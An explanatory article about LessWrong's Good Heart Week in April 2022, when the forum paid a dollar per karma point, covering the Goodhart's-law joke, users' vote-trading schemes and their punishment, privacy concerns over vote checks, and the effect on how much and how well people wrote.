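# Good Heart Week: when LessWrong paid a dollar per karma point, April 2022

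## What did LessWrong offer, and was the money real?

The web forum LessWrong ran an experiment called Good Heart Week from 1 to 7 April 2022. Readers vote on each other's writing, and the votes add up to a score called karma. For that week, new posts and comments earned "Good Heart Tokens" instead, and the forum's staff offered one US dollar for each token. The scheme appeared early on April Fools' Day as a joke about a well-known problem with incentives. Many readers thought it was only a joke until the staff announced a day later that they meant to pay.

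LessWrong is a forum about human rationality, which its members take to mean forming truer beliefs and getting better at achieving one's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, founded it in 2009 after three years of writing for a group blog called Overcoming Bias. It is a nonprofit funded by donations, and its team says in the FAQ that they hope this weakens the temptation to chase clicks and page views. Oliver Habryka put together the team that revived the site from 2017 onwards. In October 2021, six months before it offered to buy karma, the team reorganised as Lightcone Infrastructure, with the forum as one of several projects, as Habryka explained in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*

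### What a vote was worth

The LessWrong FAQ asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A user's karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written. Karma also determines how long a post stays prominent on the front page, so high scores gave writers more readers as well as standing long before LessWrong paid for them.

Votes on LessWrong have different weights. A single click casts an ordinary vote, worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. Holding the button down casts a strong vote, whose weight increases with the voter's karma. The team explains in the FAQ that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than someone who signed up yesterday. At a dollar a point, a vote's weight was also its value in dollars. The last column of the table applies to posts from the afternoon of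 2 April, when the site began tripling votes on posts.

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote | Strong vote on a post, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $1 | $3 |
| 10 | $1 | $2 | $6 |
| 100 | $1 | $3 | $9 |
| 1,000 | $2 | $6 | $18 |
| 10,000 | $2 | $9 | $27 |
| 100,000 | $2 | $13 | $39 |
| 500,000 | $2 | $16 | $48 |

The weights come from a post-2022 version of a LessWrong help page by jimrandomh and others, but they were very probably the same in April 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum uses LessWrong's voting code, and a commenter on a post there titled *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* quoted an identical scale for strong votes from a description that was already four years old. A LessWrong user's joke during the experiment about having "earned $6" by strong-downvoting somebody is slight further evidence, since a strong vote from a user with 1,000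 karma would have moved that amount.

Voting cost the voter nothing. A well-established user could give a stranger or a friend nine dollars of Lightcone's money by briefly holding down a mouse button.

### The joke

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for raising it. If a school's funding depends on exam results, for instance, teachers can raise the results by drilling pupils on old papers without improving their understanding.

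"Good Heart" is a pun on "Goodhart", and the announcement even had a list of rules headed "Good Hearts Laws". Many readers still missed it. One worked it out only after reading the whole post, and another got it some hours later while doing something else.

Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka wrote *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)* (2022) as a straight-faced argument for doing what Goodhart's law warns against. They said they had discovered that karma "is highly correlated with value", so they would pay for karma and get more value. In support, they cited the AI researcher Paul Christiano's remark that extrapolating a trend tends to beat other ways of forecasting. Posts with more karma had so far contained better insights, so they argued that more high-karma posts should lead to more insights. They wrote that other trends "are possible, but they're not probable."

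As the pun suggests, that correlation might not hold once karma was worth money. Every post behind it dated from a time when people voted for what they liked and authors wrote with no money at stake. Pace and Habryka pretended to solve this by asking participants to "really try hard" to ignore any bad incentives, such as the wish to give money to their friends.

A second set of jokes was about funders with more money than ideas. On 1 April 2021 the site had pretended to move to the newsletter platform Substack and charge for its articles. Pace and Habryka now wrote that several readers had subscribed at one bitcoin a month, that the team had thought a bitcoin was worth about $13, and that it had "spent the last year desperately trying to get rid of" the proceeds. They quoted the FTX Future Fund, a new charitable fund backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, as wanting projects that could absorb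 tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They suggested that LessWrong could be such a project if it paid ten or a hundred times as much per token. Later, they wrote, machine learning would predict how much karma a person was going to earn and pay it in advance, first at publication, then once the author had typed a title, and finally at sign-up. They imagined the mathematician Terence Tao opening an account, receiving $10 million within seconds and retiring from academia.

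Some of the post was at least partly serious. It cited two real proposals, the economist Robin Hanson's challenge coins and Christiano's impact certificates, for tokens that people can later exchange for money and whose value follows something worth caring about. A short note near the end, with no punchline, said that the work on LessWrong mattered a lot and that people doing such work ought to be able to do it full-time with financial support. A reader could take that note as the post's sincere message or as more deadpan humor.

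### The terms

Readers wondered whether the money was real partly because the rules were so specific. Each token was worth one dollar. Only new posts and comments earned tokens, which kept authors from cashing in thirteen years of archives. Only votes from accounts that already existed counted, so nobody could open new accounts to vote for themselves.

Self-votes did not count either. The software automatically casts an author's own vote on whatever they publish, and on a post that vote is a strong one. Without this rule, an author with 1,000 karma would have made six dollars just by publishing a post.

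No user could earn more than 600 tokens, and anyone with fewer than 25 would get nothing. Three strong upvotes on comments were enough to reach that minimum if they came from users with 10,000 karma, while an author upvoted only by newcomers needed votes from 25 of them. Users could take the money through PayPal or in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, or name a charity to receive it. A leaderboard at the top of the site ranked the biggest earners, whose names also appeared in colour wherever they posted.

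One commenter thought a dollar was well above what a point of karma on their own score was worth to them, but too low to pay for the work, since a post that earned 100 karma took far more than $100 worth of effort. LessWrong had paid more in September 2021, when it offered $500 for book reviews. Another commenter recalled that reviews needed roughly 50 karma to qualify, which works out to up to ten dollars a point. But the team was buying one kind of article then, and used karma only as a minimum standard.

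### Why readers doubted it

The date was the obvious reason to doubt that the money was real. LessWrong's *April Fool's* page lists the pranks its staff play nearly every year. In 2018 the prank was a new version of karma, in 2020 a virtual-reality edition of the site, and in 2021 a move to Substack. Regular readers had good reason to think the tokens were another prank.

But the same reader might have remembered that LessWrong had paid real money before. LessWrong's *Bounties (closed)*, an index of past prizes, lists the book reviews and a $1,000 contest for rationality exercises that Pace had announced in 2019. Some readers looked for clues in the rules. One thought that a joker would have set the cap at 500, and that 600 "sounds like the kind of number" people choose when they are deciding what they can afford. Another commenter, whose confidence in a payout had risen from zero to 20%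 in an hour, extrapolated the trend in the spirit of the announcement and expected to be certain well before midnight.

Because of an editing mistake, the post promised for part of 1 April that payment would come at 11:59 that night, Pacific time. When a user complained that no money had arrived, one of the two authors explained that an editor had added the line while helping to polish the text at 1:30 in the morning. The author had not noticed it until midday and had then deleted it, because it would have meant a lot of work every day. Payment would come in one lump sum after the experiment. But some users had seen the line before it was deleted, and to them the missed deadline made it look as if the offer had been a joke.

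Others took the question to Manifold, a site where users write questions and bet play money on the answers. At least two markets were about whether LessWrong would pay. A third was about whether the token scheme would outlast the day or the site would pay for posts at some other point in 2022. Its creator gave up on it after a discussion of whether the book reviews and the prizes of the Annual Review (LessWrong's yearly vote on its best older posts) should count.

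This doubt limits what we can learn from the first day, because users who were sure that no money was coming were not responding to money. They may have been playing along, or competing for a place on the leaderboard, which one commenter thought was a stronger draw than the cash.

The confusion lasted beyond 2 April. One regular reader ignored the tokens for most of the week because they had read several front-page posts that had fun with the scheme but didn't explain it. Another had learned to skip anything that looked like an April Fools' prank, and discovered late that they had earned nearly 50 tokens without trying.

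One commenter told the organisers that 1 April was the worst day of the year to start an experiment they wanted people to take seriously, because a strange announcement on that date is much more likely to be false. The organiser who replied thought it useful to have one day a year for trying odd things, and saw no reason an idea couldn't be both playful and serious. That is a fair defence of the prank but a weaker one of the experiment, because people who think they are in a game behave differently from people who think they are being paid, and on the first day nobody could tell the two groups apart.

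### The extension

Pace confirmed at 12:13 am Pacific time on 2 April, fourteen minutes after the mistaken deadline, that the payments were "actually happening". The scheme would run until the end of Thursday 7 April, and Pace did not expect to extend it further.

The case for going on was about the short run. Pace expected that payment kept up for months or years would make the site's culture worse, but thought that a week of it might get regulars, and people who usually only read, to write what they had been putting off. The first day seemed to bear this out. By Pace's reckoning people had written much more good material than on a normal day, and the best of it came from users who published drafts that had been lying around, some of them excellent. Money would not motivate everyone. It would motivate enough people, Pace suspected, to be worth the price to Lightcone, which had the resources.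 (The previous day's post had given the credit to unnamed "EA funders", meaning donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.)

One of the people who launched the week made this judgement within a day of its start, and April Fools' Day also brings the site more visitors than usual. Pace presented the week as a way of finding out.

Pace changed the terms to ban voting rings and fundraising. Employees of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, could not collect, and a user who did occasional contract work there asked whether that counted as employment. Posts would now earn more than comments. Readers had complained on the first day that it was much easier to earn karma by commenting than by writing posts, and one had suggested a multiplier of about three for posts. Pace tentatively announced four, then settled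 on three, which took effect at around 4:20 that afternoon.

The correction did not reach everybody. *How I Got So Much GHT* (Gordon Seidoh Worley, 2022), posted on the evening of 6 April with one day left, still put posts at four tokens per upvote. Worley was fourth on the leaderboard and was giving advice on earning tokens. Worley usually got 10 to 20 upvotes on a post. If each was worth a single point, a post would earn $40 to $80 by Worley's figure and $30 to $60 at the real rate. The error probably changed little, since posts were the better way to earn tokens at either rate.

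Pace's closing post, *Good Heart Week Is Over!*, went up at 11:43 pm Pacific time on 7 April. Searches found no final leaderboard, no total for what Lightcone paid and no confirmation that anyone received the money, though there is no sign that Lightcone broke its promise to pay. The sums per person were probably modest. Early in the experiment, one user said the highest-earning writer had earned around 200 tokens, and if the original cap stayed in force, nobody could have collected more than $600.

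## How did users game the votes, and how did the site respond?

The easiest way to earn tokens without writing anything worth reading was to trade upvotes with another user. In the comments on *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)*, a user called aphyer openly offered to upvote all the posts of anyone who would do the same in return. One user accepted and promised to strong-upvote the first twenty or so items on aphyer's page, but another pointed out that votes on older writing earned nothing. Someone then suggested deleting all the old writing and posting it again.

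The traders needed new comments to vote on, so aphyer and a second user, johnswentworth, filled the thread with them. One wrote "An excellent point good sir" and the other replied "You likewise, my good fellow!" They called themselves the Dark Conspiracy. They found that the software made them wait five seconds between comments. When downvotes hid the comment at the top of the chain, one of them wrote happily that only the conspirators would now see the rest. Another user told them that the site's feed of recent discussion still showed every reply, and the response was to comment faster.

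### Why a ring of two loses

The two traders made about 100 tokens each and then, one of them reported, "lost it all and then some" when other users found the thread and downvoted it. Both dropped off the leaderboard for a while.

Self-votes earned nothing, so two users trading votes could give each comment only one upvote that paid. If the partner had 10,000 karma and a strong vote worth nine tokens, an author would need 67 comments to reach the cap of 600, which would take under six minutes at one comment every five seconds. But a stranger with the same karma could cancel each comment's earnings with a strong downvote, and a second could push the comment to minus nine. The traders also had to write something and wait before each vote, whereas a downvoter only had to hold down a button.

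One of the traders gave much the same explanation when conceding defeat, saying that only two people benefited, so any group with more karma than one of them could "shut down the party". A larger ring would have been harder to stop. With ten members, each comment could have collected nine upvotes, and the downvoters would have needed enough combined voting weight to match them.

The downvotes also made it harder to recruit people to the ring. One user said they would love to join, but had noticed that most of the comments had five to seven votes and a total near zero. They concluded that outsiders were coordinating to keep the scores low, and that joining wouldn't be worthwhile.

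One opponent was displeased that the two traders gave up, having wanted the "forces of Social Coordination" to win a real fight. The opponent asked whether the traders had thought about the problem for even five minutes.

### The $557 mystery

Later that day aphyer was back at the top of the leaderboard with $557, although most of aphyer's visible comments had negative scores. One puzzled reader guessed that the site was paying about five dollars for each downvote, in which case the campaign against the ring had backfired, but thought a hack was also possible. When someone asked the pair directly, one of them said they had turned to "the Light Side" and written high-quality posts that people had legitimately upvoted. Someone replied by asking where those posts were.

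Two commenters suggested a better explanation, based on a LessWrong feature that lets an author share an unpublished draft with chosen users. If those users could vote on the draft and the votes counted towards tokens, the pair could upvote each other where nobody else could see the writing or downvote it, which would have avoided the weakness of the first scheme. At nine tokens a vote, $557 is about 62 upvotes.

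While appealing against a penalty, aphyer posed as a lawyer for "my client" and jokingly offered to delete "the criminal posts" as soon as someone explained how to delete a draft. This is the best evidence that drafts were involved, and it makes that very likely. But neither aphyer nor the moderator who imposed the penalty described the method, and the moderator mentioned only suspicious voting and posting in the notice. It is unclear how many drafts there were or whether LessWrong changed its software to stop counting votes on them.

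While the pair were still ahead, one of their opponents proposed recruiting more people to vote against them and asking the LessWrong team to stop counting whatever the pair were doing. Another regretted being unable to help because they had more urgent things to do on r/place, a shared canvas that Reddit users were colouring one pixel at a time.

### The Good Hearts police

The moderator announced "with deep surprise and betrayal and regret" that the "Good Hearts police" had caught three accounts in a criminal conspiracy, seized all their tokens and fined each of them 1,000 more. The accounts were aphyer, johnswentworth and aphyer_evil_sock_puppet. (A sock puppet is a second account run under another name, usually without admitting it.) Nobody explained what the third account had done. If aphyer opened it after the site announced the token scheme, its votes would not have earned anyone tokens,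 because only votes from existing accounts counted.

That rule had a gap, since some people already had a second account. One commenter had made a test account the day before, to debug something, and worked out that its strong votes could earn two dollars on each of 12 eligible comments. That comes to $24, a dollar short of the minimum payout, though further comments would have made up the difference. The commenter publicly promised not to do it, having just realised that LessWrong was testing whether payment could work. They didn't want to be the sort of person who ruins Petrov Day by trying random passwords. (On Petrov Day, the site's annual commemoration of a Soviet officer who declined to report a false nuclear alarm, LessWrong has trusted users not to press a button that takes down its front page.)

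The moderator said they were "clarifying" that voting rings were not allowed. The original announcement had only asked people to ignore bad incentives, and its list of rules did not mention rings. So the pair had ignored a request made in a post full of jokes, and the explicit ban came at the same time as their punishment.

In the appeal, aphyer admitted guilt and asked for a lighter sentence. The client had sworn to reform and submitted two honest articles as proof. But the fine of 1,000 tokens was about five times what the most successful writer had earned, so the client could not work it off through good behaviour. It was also more than the cap of 600.

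The moderator accepted the argument and reset the balances to the value of each user's top-level posts (posts in their own right, as opposed to comments) minus 50. The moderator admitted to "kinda winging it" to avoid adding up every relevant vote. The new balances were minus 22 for aphyer and 114 for johnswentworth. Adding the 50 back gives the value of their posts:

| User | Top-level posts | Penalty | New balance |
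|---|---|---|---|
| aphyer | 28 | 50 | −22 |
| johnswentworth | 164 | 50 | 114 |

Comments no longer counted, so the two traders lost the tokens from their trading thread and from any worthwhile comments they had made elsewhere. This left aphyer at minus 22 tokens, 47 short of the 25 needed to be paid. The other trader, johnswentworth, was already well above the minimum and in line for $114. johnswentworth had spent part of the day exchanging empty compliments for votes, but had also published posts that day, including one about the cost of college that went on to score 368 points, among the highest of any post from 1 April.

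The moderator's reply did not mention the sock puppet, so its fine presumably stood.

Everyone kept up the act. One conspirator conceded "a token victory" and promised to return. Other users adapted the scene from *Casablanca* in which a police captain closes a casino, saying he is shocked to find gambling there, just as an employee hands him his winnings. In their version, the captain was shocked to find voting rings and was handed his upvotes.

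One vote trader said they had joined in because they took it for a game. They assumed the people at Lightcone were clever enough to have foreseen vote trading on April Fools' Day and could afford the cost. They briefly considered writing a bot but decided that would be going too far. Another trader hoped the organisers planned to reverse the karma changes at the end of the day, since the scheme might otherwise do lasting damage.

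An organiser later took a less forgiving view of this distinction. The organiser wrote that paying for tokens on 1 April was silly, but taking them dishonestly was still stealing, and that someone who cheats a lot at board games seems more likely to cheat in real life. A commenter asked whether the organiser would judge an actor in the same way for liking to play villains. The organiser said yes, a little, but with many exceptions. The pair had advertised their trades under the announcement and given one account a name that identified it as a sock puppet, which makes the comparison with stealing less convincing. The hidden drafts are harder to excuse, though even then the pair were at the top of a public leaderboard that showed their total.

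### Smaller bids for votes

Other users asked for votes without forming a ring. One promised to strong-upvote every reply whose author claimed to have strong-upvoted the original comment. The user could not enforce this offer, because LessWrong does not show who cast a vote and lets people retract votes. Two users replied that they had upvoted the comment and then retracted the vote. The user who made the offer said they had expected this. The two traders in the Dark Conspiracy were less exposed to this problem because they exchanged votes on one comment after another, so either could have noticed when the points stopped arriving.

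In a subtler scheme, one user promised to read every reply to their comment and give each one zero, one or two upvotes depending on how insightful it was. There were so many comments that day that a guaranteed reader was useful, but people had to find the offer first, so the user urged everyone to upvote it. One reader strong-upvoted the comment for being clever, then strong-downvoted it for seeming to violate good faith. Another copied it and asked for upvotes too. The user admitted that the scheme exploited karma but said it was better than a plain exchange of votes, and later became less sure. Most people ignored the offer and commented elsewhere.

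Thomas Kwa's *5 Tips for Good Hearting* was a mock guide to gaming the votes. One tip was to split a good idea into several comments, because a reader can give a post only one strong upvote but can give one to each comment. Kwa put each tip in its own comment. Another tip was to write low-effort posts. Kwa estimated that few posts would earn more than about 300 tokens, and that one that did might take 20 hours, or about 15 tokens an hour. The typical post earned 20 to 25 tokens, so one written in an hour would earn more for the time spent.

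Kwa also posted two comments that readers could downvote to cancel out the tokens Kwa would get from their upvotes on the guide. At one point Kwa's total was minus 17. A commenter who thought this unfair gave Kwa 25 tokens' worth of strong upvotes and asked for half the proceeds, $12.50, by Venmo. By the commenter's figures, the upvotes brought Kwa's total to eight tokens, too few to be paid anything.

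### The donation lottery

On 1 April, Gordon Seidoh Worley announced a donation lottery and asked readers to upvote it. Worley would give away the money those votes earned, and a draw would decide where it went. If LessWrong turned out not to be paying, or the votes earned less than $600, Worley would top up the donation to $600. One supporter urged people in the vote-trading thread to upvote the lottery instead, writing, "Let's take LW for all its got and donate it to a good cause!"

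This was still a way to get votes for something other than the writing. A reader who thought the post was worthless could upvote it anyway, because the vote sent Lightcone's money to charity and cost the reader nothing.

Worley also wanted to finish first, and said he was after as many "internet points" as he could get. In a comment under the announcement, he offered another $1,000 for the winner of the lottery if Worley ended the experiment at the top of the leaderboard. To discourage competing bids, he said that if somebody else offered, say, $1,001 for the same purpose and finished first, he would give his $1,000 to whichever charity he thought that person would most dislike, as long as it did no net harm. The offer would have cost Worley more than the cap allowed him to earn.

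Worley withdrew the side offer when LessWrong extended the experiment beyond April Fools' Day, saying that it no longer made sense. He still had to pay out the lottery, and in *How I Got So Much GHT*, written near the end of the week, he put that commitment at $1,000 or more, regardless of what the votes brought in. Every token he earned would reduce what he had to pay out of his own pocket, so he began writing ordinary posts, mostly about his job in software engineering. He thought those posts benefited from the attention the lottery attracted and from the organisers' decision to name it as an example of what they were banning.

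### Voters turn against the requests

Some users wondered whether competitors were also downvoting each other. One had noticed aggressive downvoting over several hours and suspected people who wanted to climb the leaderboard. Votes were anonymous, so there was no way to check. Downvoting a rival improved a user's rank but earned them no money, because LessWrong paid a fixed dollar per token rather than dividing up a prize.

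Another user replied that they had "sent out a call" for people to downvote blatant exploitation and upvote those taking part in good faith. That campaign could also explain a burst of downvotes that looked like an attack by rivals.

One commenter said that people upvoted or at least tolerated low-effort requests for money early in the day, but later punished them with strong downvotes. The commenter thought this boded well for paying writers in future, since users could deal with the exploiters themselves. That is one person's impression, but the collapse of the trading thread fits it. Readers did not punish every request, though. The lottery was also a request for votes, and its post finished with a score of 72.

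Jackson Wagner was less reassured in *Taking Good Heart Tokens Seriously, So Help Me God* (2022), also posted on the first day. Wagner assumed for the sake of argument that users would always "search out and destroy" groups that traded upvotes, but argued that payment could still encourage people to publish more drafts of lower quality. Users can easily recognise a chain of empty comments, but they have much less reason to downvote a hurried post that is only slightly worse than it could have been.

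The policing also relied on volunteers. One user suggested paying whoever downvoted a bad comment the dollar that the downvote saved. Another asked who would decide whether the comment was bad. Without a good answer to that question, people could have earned money by downvoting anything.

### The rules of 2 April

Pace's ban on voting rings and fundraising took effect immediately, and he said the team would remove and ban users who broke it. The tripled rate for posts made a ban on rings more necessary. A strong vote from a partner with 10,000 karma was now worth $27 on a post, so 23 posts with one such vote each would have reached the original cap.

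Pace also announced that the team would check the votes for suspicious behaviour at the end of the week, while trying not to find out who had cast them. An organiser said they expected to look at account numbers and avoid usernames. If they found something egregious, one person could check the voter's identity without telling the rest of the team. The team already monitored anonymised votes and made occasional spot checks, but one user objected on privacy grounds and considered leaving the site.

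The same user often found things to read by browsing the pages of people they had enjoyed talking to. If two people browsed each other's pages and upvoted what they liked, their honest votes would look very much like a trade. The organiser assured the user that anyone who wasn't consciously trading votes had nothing to worry about, and thought it quite likely that nobody would try to game the votes.

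LessWrong does not appear to have published the results of the check or confirmed that it took place, so it is unclear whether anyone kept trading votes more discreetly after 2 April.

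## Did payment improve the writing, and whom did it put off?

Pace extended the experiment in the hope that a week of payment would get people to write what they had been putting off. They certainly wrote more. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists the forum's posts by day, with 10 for 31 March and 35 for 1 April. (It goes by Universal Time, or UTC, which was seven hours ahead of the Pacific time used for the experiment.)

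### Twice as many posts

People save up jokes for April Fools' Day, but the date brought no such jump in 2021. GreaterWrong lists 11 posts for 31 March that year and 13 for 1 April, the day of the Substack prank. In 2022 the extra posting also continued after April Fools' Day, peaking on 5 April, three days after Pace confirmed that the money was real.

| Day (UTC) | Paid week, 1 to 7 April | Next week, 8 to 14 April |
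|---|---|---|
| Friday | 35 | 23 |
| Saturday | 28 | 15 |
| Sunday | at least 20 | 10 |
| Monday | 31 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 37 | 22 |
| Wednesday | 32 | 16 |
| Thursday | about 25 | 10 |
| Total | about 208 or more | 116 |

Ten of the posts from 8 April went up before midnight Pacific time, while LessWrong was still paying. Counted in Pacific time, the paid week had roughly 215 posts and the next seven days had 107.

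The second week could be an unfair comparison, because anyone who published old drafts during the paid week had fewer left to post afterwards. One participant planned to look at 8 to 22 April for a rise or fall, but wasn't confident which to expect. The days listed on GreaterWrong show no obvious slump. Thursday 14 April had 10 posts, the same as Thursday 31 March, and the following Friday and Saturday had 13 and 11.

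Some of the extra posts had nothing to do with money. Yudkowsky published a despairing essay about AI on the evening of 1 April, and other users spent days replying to it. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 also came out that week. Judging by their titles, at least eight posts discussed one of these models or replied to Yudkowsky's essay, but that is a small share of the more than 100 extra posts.

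A few prolific users account for much more of it. The user lsusr published nine posts during the paid week, Gordon Seidoh Worley and Benquo eight each, and johnswentworth seven. In the next seven days the four published one post in total, Worley's announcement of the winner of his donation lottery. All eight of Benquo's posts also appeared on Benquo's own blog, and five went up on LessWrong within six minutes. Only new content was supposed to earn tokens. Another user, who had copied over two posts published elsewhere before the experiment began, asked whether those were allowed.

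### Were the posts any good?

The scores suggest that the typical post was about as good as usual. The median post from 1 to 6 April has 22 points, while the median from the end of payment to 14 April is about 20. The number of popular posts doubled, as did overall activity, with 22 posts of at least 100 points from 1 to 7 April and 11 from the week after payment ended.

These scores include votes cast long after the experiment, so they don't show what anyone earned. They are also a doubtful measure of quality for that week, because LessWrong was paying for karma. Readers who could give an author a dollar at no cost to themselves might have voted more generously. But readers also had twice as many posts to choose from, which should have pushed scores down.

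Pace thought karma was a much better measure of a post's quality than views, and that passing LessWrong's Annual Review was better still. When a user suggested showing authors how many people had viewed their posts, he replied that views were a terrible guide to what was good. One of the twenty most-viewed posts in the site's history was a bad joke about having an orange for a head. In the Annual Review, users write reviews of the candidates before a vote, and about 50 posts make the final selection.

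Searches found no list of the posts selected for 2022. GreaterWrong does show which posts received reviews. Five of those it lists from 1 to 7 April did:

- *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*
- *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*
- *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*
- *Call For Distillers*
- *Greyed Out Options*

Five posts from 8 to 14 April also received reviews, although that week had only about half as many posts as the paid week. This is the only comparison in which the paid week does not do better, but the numbers are too small to conclude much.

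### The most popular posts

Three posts from 1 April (dates here are in Pacific time) stand out for their scores on GreaterWrong: Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" essay (381 points), johnswentworth's *Accounting For College Costs* (368) and Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger* (353). The month's highest-scoring post, the one about containment, went up on 4 April and has 698 points.

Little besides the dates connects these essays to the money. Yudkowsky's takes about 18 minutes to read and Veedrac's about 16, and both appeared some 15 hours after the token announcement. The two could have written their essays that day, but it is at least as likely that they had already started them. Another popular post from 1 April, *New Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, explained research that a different user had linked to the day before, so it had an obvious reason to appear when it did.

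*Accounting For College Costs* is the best candidate for a post prompted by the payments, because johnswentworth, who wrote it, had spent part of the day trading upvotes and clearly wanted tokens. But johnswentworth also wrote for LessWrong in ordinary weeks, and may only have published the essay a little sooner than planned.

Most of its points also came too late to earn anything. When the moderator reset johnswentworth's balance on 1 April, all of that user's posts together were worth 164 tokens. The three posts johnswentworth published that day now have a total of 475 points.

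### What the writers said

Users' accounts are better evidence that money made a difference. One said it had prompted them to write a new post, publish a draft from the year before and start on an idea they had had for months. They held that last post until two in the morning so it would appear in Sunday's list and presumably stay visible for longer. Another had already written a post they would not otherwise have written and expected to write one or two more. They found the week useful partly as a deadline.

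The user AprilSR expected to make about $70 from the first day and doubted that they had created nearly that much value. But the money had made them put effort into the site, and they thought that if the payments continued, they would spend several hours a week on writing that might be worth more. Prizes for outstanding posts didn't motivate AprilSR in this way, because they didn't expect to win one any time soon. This is a reasonable argument for paying small sums per vote, since a prize mainly motivates people who think they could win it.

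Jackson Wagner called the tokens "obviously insane" in a post on the first day, but admitted that the promise of a dollar per upvote had motivated him to write it.

The extension may also have improved the quality of posts. One user had been tempted on 1 April to publish more drafts before they were ready. With several days left, the user had a reason to spend time improving the drafts and worried less that they would get lost among everyone else's posts.

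Readers disagreed about the results. One could barely keep up with the amount of "brilliant content". Another, claiming to come from the future, commented under Pace's announcement that the scheme had "incentivized a lot of posts that were kind of shit". They could both have been right, since the number of posts had doubled.

### Writing for votes

The rules allowed users to write whatever they thought would earn the most votes. This favoured posts that were quick to write, as Kwa had pointed out in the mock guide. The week's median of 22 tokens was within Kwa's estimate of 20 to 25 for a typical post.

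Kwa also noted that a few very successful posts pull the average well above the median, which further favors quick posts. The paid week showed the same pattern, with an average of about 47.

The tripled rate for posts did not fix this. It made posts more attractive than comments, but quick posts gained as much as slow ones. If the 600-token cap still applied, slow posts gained less. A 20-hour post with 300 points would have hit the cap and earned $30 an hour, while a one-hour post with 20 to 25 points would have earned $60 to $75.

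Kwa also advised writing about current events. A post gets most of its votes during its two to four days on the front page, so there was no point in writing something that people would remember for years. Posts that readers appreciated only in hindsight were the worst choice for this purpose. The Annual Review is meant to find such posts, but a scheme that paid for one week of votes could hardly reward them.

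Kwa was joking, but Worley followed a similar strategy in earnest. In *How I Got So Much GHT*, he said he first asked readers what they wanted him to write about, and nobody answered. He had a full-time job and did not want to spend long on writing, so he wrote about the job. Each post took one or two hours, including light editing. He wrote from personal experience about things he knew well, and avoided anything controversial or specialised. That ruled out AI safety, Zen and epistemology (the study of how people come to know things), which is close to the purpose of LessWrong.

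He also posted every day, linked back to his earlier posts, and published a second one if the first did badly. It worked well enough to put him in the top five:

| Worley's post | Score |
|---|---|
| *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* | 83 |
| *How Real Moral Mazes (in Bay Area startups)?* | 48 |
| *Software Engineering: Getting Hired and Promoted* | 38 |
| *You get one story detail* | 38 |
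| *My Superpower: OODA Loops* | 21 |
| *What are rationalists worst at?* | 11 |

Worley thought his reputation had helped. He called himself a "solid B-list" contributor and pointed out that readers will open a vaguely titled post by a famous author but ignore one by a stranger. He also thought he had been lucky, because if enough of the site's best-known writers had tried as hard as he did, he might have dropped off the leaderboard after the first day.

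He decided to "dramatically lower" his standard for what was worth posting. Readers would ignore what didn't interest them, and were sometimes excited by something he had thought too slight to write up. He also suspected that careful editing gained him little and might even have made his posts worse.

This is useful advice for someone who holds back too much. But Worley chose his topics to please as many voters as possible, so their approval doesn't show that these were the most valuable things he could have written. He seems to have known this, and promised to go back to writing about epistemology some other time, even if it bothered people.

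### The people it put off

Other users wanted to write less. One did not want to seem to be "grubbing for money", and feared that voters looking for cheats would treat honest comments harshly. Another felt that downvoting an unclear or inaccurate comment now took money from its author, and asked whether LessWrong had intended to discourage downvotes.

A third user pointed out that almost winning a lottery feels different from not entering. If nobody had offered them $200 for writing comments, they would never have missed it, but now that it seemed within reach, they would mind not getting it.

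One regular commenter assumed that the payments were part of the joke but still felt "rather ugh" about taking part in something named after Goodhart's law. They did not think their reluctance made the experiment a mistake, because they mostly wrote comments, which they considered good but never "game-changing". They thought the site would probably be better off if they commented much less and someone else posted a bit more. The scheme pushed another user to finish a draft but made them warier of commenting.

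If this was common, the post counts make the week look better than it was, because they include the posts that payment attracted but not the comments it discouraged.

Pace had also hoped to draw out people who usually only read. One of them, who had dismissed the scheme as a joke, said they would probably have taken part more if they had understood it. But the week may have brought in some new people. *I discovered LessWrong… during Good Heart Week*, a post from 7 April with 51 points, links to *Replacing Karma with Good Heart Tokens (Worth $1!)*.

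### TLW and the vote check

The most serious complaint came from TLW, the user who objected on privacy grounds to the check on suspicious votes. TLW asked whether there was a way to opt out of the experiment, to avoid worrying about what counted as a voting ring.

A member of the team replied that the moderators' existing spot checks were much the same, so if this was a problem, it had been one for a long time. TLW answered that Good Heart Week made the practice normal for "trivial" purposes. Pace did not think trying to take hundreds or thousands of dollars was trivial, and expected that payment companies investigated much smaller frauds.

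He then gave what he considered a better version of TLW's argument, which was that paying for votes had given people a reason to attack the site, and that defending it would reduce users' privacy. Pace agreed that this was a real drawback but thought the experiment was worthwhile, partly because he expected that nobody would try to attack it. That expectation was optimistic, since a moderator had just fined three accounts for vote trading.

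TLW had other worries about anonymity. It is hard to receive money without revealing who you are, and the 25-token minimum shut out people who open an account to make a single sensitive comment. Well-regarded users would also have a new reason to avoid saying anything risky. Another commenter, who was not on the team, said they had not thought of this last point at all.

One commenter questioned whether it was fair to change the stakes on a joke. They compared LessWrong to the host of a board game who announces halfway through that the tokens are now worth real money, and that taking them against the rules is the same as stealing from the host's purse. Some honest players would leave, the commenter argued, because an innocent mistake could now get them into serious trouble. They would have less reason to object if they had entered a tournament knowing that there were cash prizes.

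TLW also proposed a compromise in which LessWrong would refuse to pay for votes that looked suspicious but otherwise monitor users no more closely than before. TLW said this would have helped a great deal, though it would not have fully solved the problem. The downside for the organisers would have been very small, since an honest user wrongly denied a few dollars would be much less upset than one who feared exposure.

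Pace called the board game a good analogy. To show that he took privacy seriously, he mentioned that he had helped run a campaign to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the real name of the blogger Scott Alexander. The week before, he had removed a mention of a LessWrong user's identity from a comment within five minutes.

He also admitted that he had misjudged how people would react. He had expected most users to find the week fun, or silly and irritating but soon over, and had not considered that someone might find it threatening enough to leave.

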